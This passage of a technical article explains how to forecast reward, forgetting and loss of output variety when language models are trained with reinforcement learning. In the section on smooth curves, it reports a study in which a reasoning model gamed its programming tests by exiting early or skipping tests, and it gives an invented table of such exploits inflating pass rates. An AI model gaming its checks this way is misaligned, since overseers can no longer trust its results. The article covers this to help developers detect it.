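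The forecasts also worked best for stable recipes. Khatri and colleagues tried some design choices that became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and an early curve can't show that a later run will remain stable. Their final recipe, ScaleRL, combines choices that kept training stable and efficient. At moderate batch sizes, it made little difference whether they used a batch for more problems or more attempts per problem. The later *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) covers how to scale this sampling compute.

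The formula is also limited to describing a rise towards a ceiling, whereas Gao and colleagues' laws can describe a decline. A good fit therefore doesn't show what a later decline would look like. The same check supplies both the training reward and the validation score, so in the terms used for learned rewards, the curve forecasts the proxy reward on new problems.

### Forecasting the pass rate from entropy

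Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, relate performance to entropy instead of compute. Their curve is

R = b − a × exp(H)

where H is the policy's entropy and a and b are positive constants fitted to data. Performance rises as entropy falls, and reaches its ceiling of b − a when entropy is zero. With invented values of a = 0.1 and b = 0.7, the pass rate is 43% at an entropy of 1 nat, 54% at 0.5 and 59% at 0.1, with a ceiling of 60%. At 0.1 nats, further training of the same kind could add only about one point.

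The curve implies that training uses up a limited supply of entropy. Cai and colleagues warn that a policy that becomes overconfident early has too little variety left to discover better solutions. A developer can try to avoid this by changing the training recipe. For example, Khatri and colleagues started from an algorithm that uses DAPO's looser upper limit on probability increases, a common way to keep outputs varied. But changing how entropy falls may also change the curve's constants, so a fit from one recipe may not apply to another.

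Low entropy doesn't cause good performance either. When a majority vote supplied the reward, answers became less varied while accuracy collapsed.

### Are the solutions new or only more likely?

Researchers disagree about whether training on verifiable rewards teaches a model to solve new problems or mainly raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

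Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k. Suppose the base model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 2% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Averaged over the two problems, pass@1 rises from 26% to 48%, but pass@100 falls from 93% to 50%.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. Trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The researchers concluded that training makes sampling more efficient without extending the range of problems the model can solve.

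The main opposing evidence comes from *ProRL* (2025), which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps, or 16,000 GPU-hours, on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Training kept a KL penalty, periodically reset the reference policy and controlled entropy. The trained model outperformed its base model over a wide range of k, and solved some tasks that the base model failed on every attempt. *ProRL* describes these solutions as new strategies.

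Both kinds of evidence have a weakness. A model that fails all 256 attempts at a problem probably has a success rate below about 1.2%, but not necessarily zero. A solution with a probability of one in 10,000 would usually be missing from such a sample, yet training could make it 90% likely with a KL divergence from the base model of only about 8 nats. When k is large, a model can also score well on pass@k by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time.

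In one of the 2026 replies, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues address the problem of luck by counting an attempt as a success only if both its reasoning and its answer are correct. On this measure, they find that training extends what the model can solve. Others who argue that training creates new abilities say it combines simple skills the base model already has to solve problems it couldn't solve before. By contrast, *The Invisible Leash* argues that the base model strictly limits what training can reach.

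Wang and colleagues side with the view that training mostly amplifies existing solutions, because later updates reinforce directions that appear early. However, they measured outputs only on solutions that the base model had written, so their test can't detect solutions that the base model would almost never write. A straight path in the weights also doesn't rule out abrupt changes in behaviour.

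Cai and colleagues provide more direct evidence for amplification. When the base model continued from the first 20 tokens of the rank-1 model's solution, it was nearly as accurate as the fully trained model. The base model could evidently finish many of these problems if it started well. It also assigned the trained models' solutions about the same probability as its own.

The two views may describe different runs. Short training on problems that the base model sometimes solves has plenty of existing solutions to reinforce. Longer training on a wider range of tasks gives rare solutions more time to appear and become common. Someone forecasting a run needs to know how often the base model produces the solutions that matter. If a large sample contains none of them, the forecaster can't tell from that sample whether training will find them.

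### Why a smooth curve doesn't guarantee real progress

Regular movement of the weights does not guarantee good results. When Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 42% to 32%. The weights still followed straight lines almost as closely, with a median R² of 0.835 compared with 0.845, so a developer who saw only the linear fits could not have told the two runs apart.

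Pass rates can also be misleading. In Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, performance on separate benchmarks stopped improving while the pass rate on held-out problems from the training set kept rising, so this was not visible from the pass rate alone. Larger batches avoided the plateau.

The more serious risk is that a model learns to satisfy the tests without doing the task. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) documents this in an OpenAI reasoning model trained on programming tasks. The model found ways to end a program before all the tests had run, or to skip tests, so that unfinished work counted as a success. The check ran as programmed, but its result no longer showed whether the code worked. A second language model could detect this behaviour by reading the first one's reasoning.

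In the following invented run, the pass rate behaves like one of Khatri and colleagues' curves, while genuine solutions peak and then decline.

| Compute (GPU-hours) | Genuine solutions | Passes by exploiting the tests | Measured pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 2,000 | 50% | 4% | 54% |
| 4,000 | 52% | 9% | 61% |
| 8,000 | 47% | 17% | 64% |

Held-out problems don't help here if the same weak tests grade the solutions. A developer needs a second check that training never uses, such as stricter tests or a person reading a random sample of passing solutions. The earlier correction for misled evaluators also works for weak tests, but it again needs a new measurement at each checkpoint, because the share of wrong solutions that pass can change during training. In this run, it rises from 8% at 2,000 GPU-hours to 32% at 8,000.

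## How to predict lost abilities and lost variety

The forecasts so far covered the quality of answers to the training prompts, but training also changes how the model answers other prompts. A model trained on chemistry questions may get worse at following instructions or writing code, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. It may also give almost the same answer every time where the base model gave several good ones. Distance from the base model predicts forgetting to some extent, but it predicts lost variety much less well.

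### Distance on the new task, losses on old ones

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate answers from another source. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a 7-billion-parameter robot model on picking up a can. The reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. Stronger language models wrote the answers for the supervised runs on mathematics and chemistry.

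The researchers then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including general knowledge, instruction following and programming, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers. They tried many settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between the new task and the other tasks. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task and hardly changed scores on the others. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar performance on the new task only with large losses on the others.

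The best predictor of these losses was KL(base, optimised), measured on prompts from the new task. In the language models, a quadratic curve in this KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers also ran an image-classification test small enough to allow about 500 runs per method. A network first learned to classify both clothes and digits, then trained on digits alone, and forgetting was the loss of accuracy on clothes. In this test, a quadratic curve in the same KL explained 96% of the variation. KL in the opposite direction explained 93%, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%.

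This kind of predictor is convenient because it needs no data from the old tasks. However, the researchers fitted both curves to finished runs, so the high R² values do not show how well the curves would forecast a new run.

### The oracle experiment

KL and forgetting could be correlated because something else about supervised fine-tuning increases both. The image test offered a way to check this, because the network only had to classify digits as even or odd. Any even label counted as correct for a picture of a 4, so many different sets of labels were equally accurate.

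Suppose the base model gives each of the five even labels a probability of 16%, or 80% in total. A policy that always answers "0" is perfectly accurate and has a KL(policy, base) of 1.83 nats. A policy that gives each even label a probability of 20% is just as accurate, but its KL is only 0.22 nats. For every image, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfectly accurate distribution closest to the base model, which they called the oracle distribution, and drew labels from it for supervised training.

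The network trained on oracle labels forgot less than the one trained with reinforcement learning. A network given ordinary supervised training on arbitrary correct labels forgot more than either, although only its labels differed from those of the first network. The advantage of reinforcement learning therefore can't come entirely from its algorithm. In a second test, supervised training on the outputs of a network trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's balance of learning and forgetting.

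This is better evidence about cause than the correlation is, but it comes only from the image test. Changing the labels also changes things other than the KL, since oracle labels vary between similar images and labels such as "always 0" don't. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain how a larger KL on the new task damages old abilities.

### Why reinforcement learning moves the model less

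Reinforcement learning is on-policy, meaning the model learns from responses it has just written. Training can therefore only reinforce responses the model already gives with some frequency, whereas supervised fine-tuning may train the model on answers it would almost never write.

GRPO also differs from supervised fine-tuning in learning from wrong answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues tested the effect of this separately from that of on-policy data on the chemistry task. They found that on-policy data explained the difference in behaviour. An on-policy method that learned only from correct answers behaved much like GRPO, while a method that learned from both correct and incorrect answers written by other models behaved much like supervised fine-tuning.

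In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference to the balance of learning and forgetting, except in Llama models trained on instruction following. That balance depended more on how recently the model had written its training data. Supervised training caused severe forgetting when the base model had written all the correct answers before training began, but forgetting was mild or absent when the current model wrote new ones at the start of each pass through the data.

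It is surprising that training on the base model's own answers failed, because keeping only the correct ones gives a sample from the always-correct distribution with the smallest KL(policy, base), as the oracle labels did in the image test. The likely cause is the small sample. Chen and colleagues drew five responses per prompt, far too few to represent all the ways of writing a correct answer, so the model may have learned to imitate those particular texts. The image test avoided this problem because it had only ten possible labels.

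Training on on-policy data does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities either. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that sees extra feedback corrects the model's own responses token by token. They trained the model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. With one version of the method, the mathematics score fell from 56% to 34% as the model learned the later tasks, and the tool-use score ended at 10%. The model trained with GRPO learned the early tasks more slowly but finished above the base model in every category.

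Theory also gives only limited support to the claim that reinforcement learning preserves old behaviour better than supervised training. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) models old and new behaviour as two separate clusters of responses, and proves that supervised training on new data alone drives the old cluster's share to zero. But *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out that in this kind of comparison, the objective representing reinforcement learning has a target that still includes old behaviour, so part of its advantage comes from the target. In Chen and colleagues' own simulations, reinforcement learning also began to forget when the new behaviour was far from anything the model already did.

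### Where KL predicts forgetting poorly

Chen and colleagues measured KL(base, optimised) for their two smallest models. "Own answers" means supervised training on the base model's correct answers, and "other answers" means supervised training on answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each cell gives the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points, followed by the KL.

| Model and method | Instruction following | General knowledge | Arithmetic puzzles |
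|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, own answers | 6.9; KL 52.4 | 34.6; KL 39.3 | 25.3; KL 796.7 |
| Llama 1B, other answers | 26.2; KL 61.1 | 28.9; KL 48.4 | 24.2; KL 1,254.7 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 1.6; KL 2.6 | 0.3; KL 4.1 | −0.6; KL 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, own answers | 3.0; KL 25.0 | 14.0; KL 3.0 | 19.5; KL 896.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B, other answers | 6.2; KL 47.8 | 11.9; KL 9.2 | 29.5; KL 846.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6; KL 1.5 | 0.5; KL 0.4 | 0.9; KL 34.9 |

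Across all 18 runs, the correlation between KL and loss is 0.52, so a straight line in KL explains only 27% of the variation. The correlation is low in large part because the runs mix tasks. Training on general knowledge led to a loss of 14 points at a KL of 3, while training on arithmetic puzzles led to no loss at a KL of 71. Within each column, the correlations are 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90.

Even these figures, from six runs each, mainly reflect the gap between GRPO and supervised training. KL was good at separating GRPO from supervised training, but no better than guessing at ranking the two supervised methods, where the run with the larger KL forgot less in four of six comparisons.

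Other tests from 2026 are mixed too:

- Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, found less forgetting after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, although the KL from the base model was larger. They used a single 3-billion-parameter model, and the reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so it was not a clean comparison of the two methods.
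- *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) found that scores for safety and helpfulness fell as KL grew during later fine-tuning. Helpfulness fell consistently from about 0.3 nats per token, which is 150 nats over a 500-token response.

One possible reason for the mixed results is that KL measured on new prompts need not reflect changes on old ones. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent tasks in sequence. With GRPO, average accuracy fell from 59.3%, measured just after training on each task, to 48.5% on the same tasks at the end of the sequence. With supervised fine-tuning, it fell from 62.8% to 40.3%. The drop with GRPO was about half as large, but still serious.

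Luo and colleagues prove that the loss on an old task is at most

B × √(K/2)

where B is the range of the old task's reward and K is KL(old policy, new policy) per response, measured on the old task's prompts. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, guaranteeing a loss of at most 5 percentage points requires a K of 0.005 nats or less. Above 2 nats the bound exceeds 100 points and says nothing. It is far too loose for a forecast, but it does show which prompts matter.

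KL on the new task's prompts can be a useful warning sign of forgetting, but the usual penalty on it gave little protection. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the penalty made new tasks harder to learn without consistently improving final accuracy across model sizes. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) also found that it had only a modest effect. In supervised fine-tuning on documents, *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that a KL penalty reduced forgetting for some models and datasets but not others.

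### Closer than supervised fine-tuning, further than necessary

*RL's Razor* finds that reinforcement learning moves a model less than supervised fine-tuning does at similar performance. Monteiro Paes and colleagues find that PPO and GRPO fall well short of the highest reward possible at their KL. Both can be true, because the second finding is relative to an ideal policy at the same KL, not to supervised fine-tuning.

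Suppose a base model solves 30% of problems, and training it with either reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning raises this to 70%. The smallest KL(policy, base) that allows this improvement is 0.34 nats. If the KL was 2 nats after reinforcement learning and 10 after supervised fine-tuning, the reinforcement learning model would be much closer to the base model, but its KL would still be about six times the minimum.

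The two studies also measure KL in opposite directions. The forgetting curves use KL(base, optimised) and the reward limit uses KL(optimised, base), so a KL value from one study cannot be looked up on the other's curve.

*RL's Razor* itself also uses both directions. Its theorem is that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy with the smallest KL(policy, base) among those that always succeed. Its empirical law for forgetting uses the other direction, KL(base, policy). Both directions predicted forgetting well in the image test, but that result is experimental and doesn't follow from the theorem.

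### How optimisation reduces variety

Optimising a learned reward can remove good answers even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. Suppose the base model gives two good answers equally often, and 55% of labellers prefer A to B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's score is then 0.2 higher. The exact solution of the penalised objective raises the labellers' odds to the power 1/λ:

| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B | KL (nats) |
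|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 0.005 |
| 0.1 | 88% | 12% | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 2% | 0.60 |

Nearly half of the labellers preferred B, yet at λ = 0.05 the policy hardly ever produces it. The same happens when answers differ in tone, structure or point of view.

With a pass-or-fail reward, all correct answers score the same, so the exact solution keeps their relative frequencies. Ordinary training may change them. The theorem in *RL's Razor* assumes that each update fits the reweighted distribution almost exactly, but a real update is a small gradient step that reinforces common answers more because the policy samples them more often.

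A small calculation shows how much this can matter. The policy has one adjustable score for each of three responses and is trained by exact policy gradient, without a KL penalty, until it is 99% accurate.

| | Base model | Closest policy with 99% accuracy | Policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct answer | 40% | 79% | 96% |
| Rarer correct answer | 10% | 20% | 3% |
| Wrong answer | 50% | 1% | 1% |
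| KL(policy, base), in nats | 0 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

The chance that two correct answers differ is 32% under the closest policy and only 6% after policy-gradient training. With further training, the rarer correct answer would eventually disappear. The numbers would differ in a real network, which shares its parameters between responses, but the reward gives no incentive to keep the rarer answer.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, 2023) found that reinforcement learning from human feedback generalised better to new inputs than supervised fine-tuning, but made outputs substantially less varied. West and Potts (*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, 2025) found that base models were better than their aligned versions at generating random numbers, playing games that reward unpredictability and writing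 original text. Aligned models go through several stages of training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of reward optimisation. For verifiable rewards, Yue and colleagues' finding that base models overtake trained ones when both have many attempts also suggests a loss of ability or variety.

KL predicts this loss poorly, so developers have to measure variety directly. In the last table, a policy that keeps both correct answers and one that has nearly lost one of them differ in KL by only 0.12 nats, or 0.11 nats when KL is taken in the opposite direction. Conversely, a trivial change such as a fixed greeting can produce a large KL while the answers otherwise stay as varied as before.

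### A side-effect check

The sample sizes here are starting points.

1. Before training, choose benchmarks for the abilities that users rely on, including safety. Instruction following, mathematics and programming deserve a place because they can be fragile. When *Updating Parametric Knowledge* fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on news-style documents, it lost 25 points on hard mathematics and 15 on instruction following, but only 1 on a general reasoning benchmark.
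2. Add tasks that resemble the training task without matching it. With self-distillation, Wang and colleagues found the largest losses on tasks at an intermediate distance from the training data, while very similar and very different tasks mostly improved.
3. Score the base model on every benchmark. With 1,000 questions and an accuracy near 60%, the standard error is about 1.5 points, so a loss of 1 point means little.
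4. Draw 16 responses from the base model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. Set aside the unacceptable ones, then record how often two acceptable responses to the same prompt differ in substance. Without this step, a policy that merely stopped giving bad answers would seem to have lost variety.
5. Repeat these measurements at several checkpoints, with the same temperature and length limit. Log KL in both directions, on the training prompts and on prompts from the other benchmarks.
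6. Plot each loss against KL. If the points follow a smooth curve, use it to estimate the loss at the next checkpoint of the same run. A curve from another task may be badly wrong.
7. If a loss exceeds what users can accept, return to an earlier checkpoint, or retrain with some general data mixed in.

The evidence for mixing in general data comes from supervised training. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) combined this mixing with a KL penalty. With a penalty coefficient of 0.001, models learned the new task as well as they did under standard fine-tuning and forgot less than a seventh as much. A coefficient of 0.01 nearly eliminated forgetting but slightly reduced learning. These coefficients may not suit reinforcement learning, so a developer who borrows the method has to check the retrained model again.
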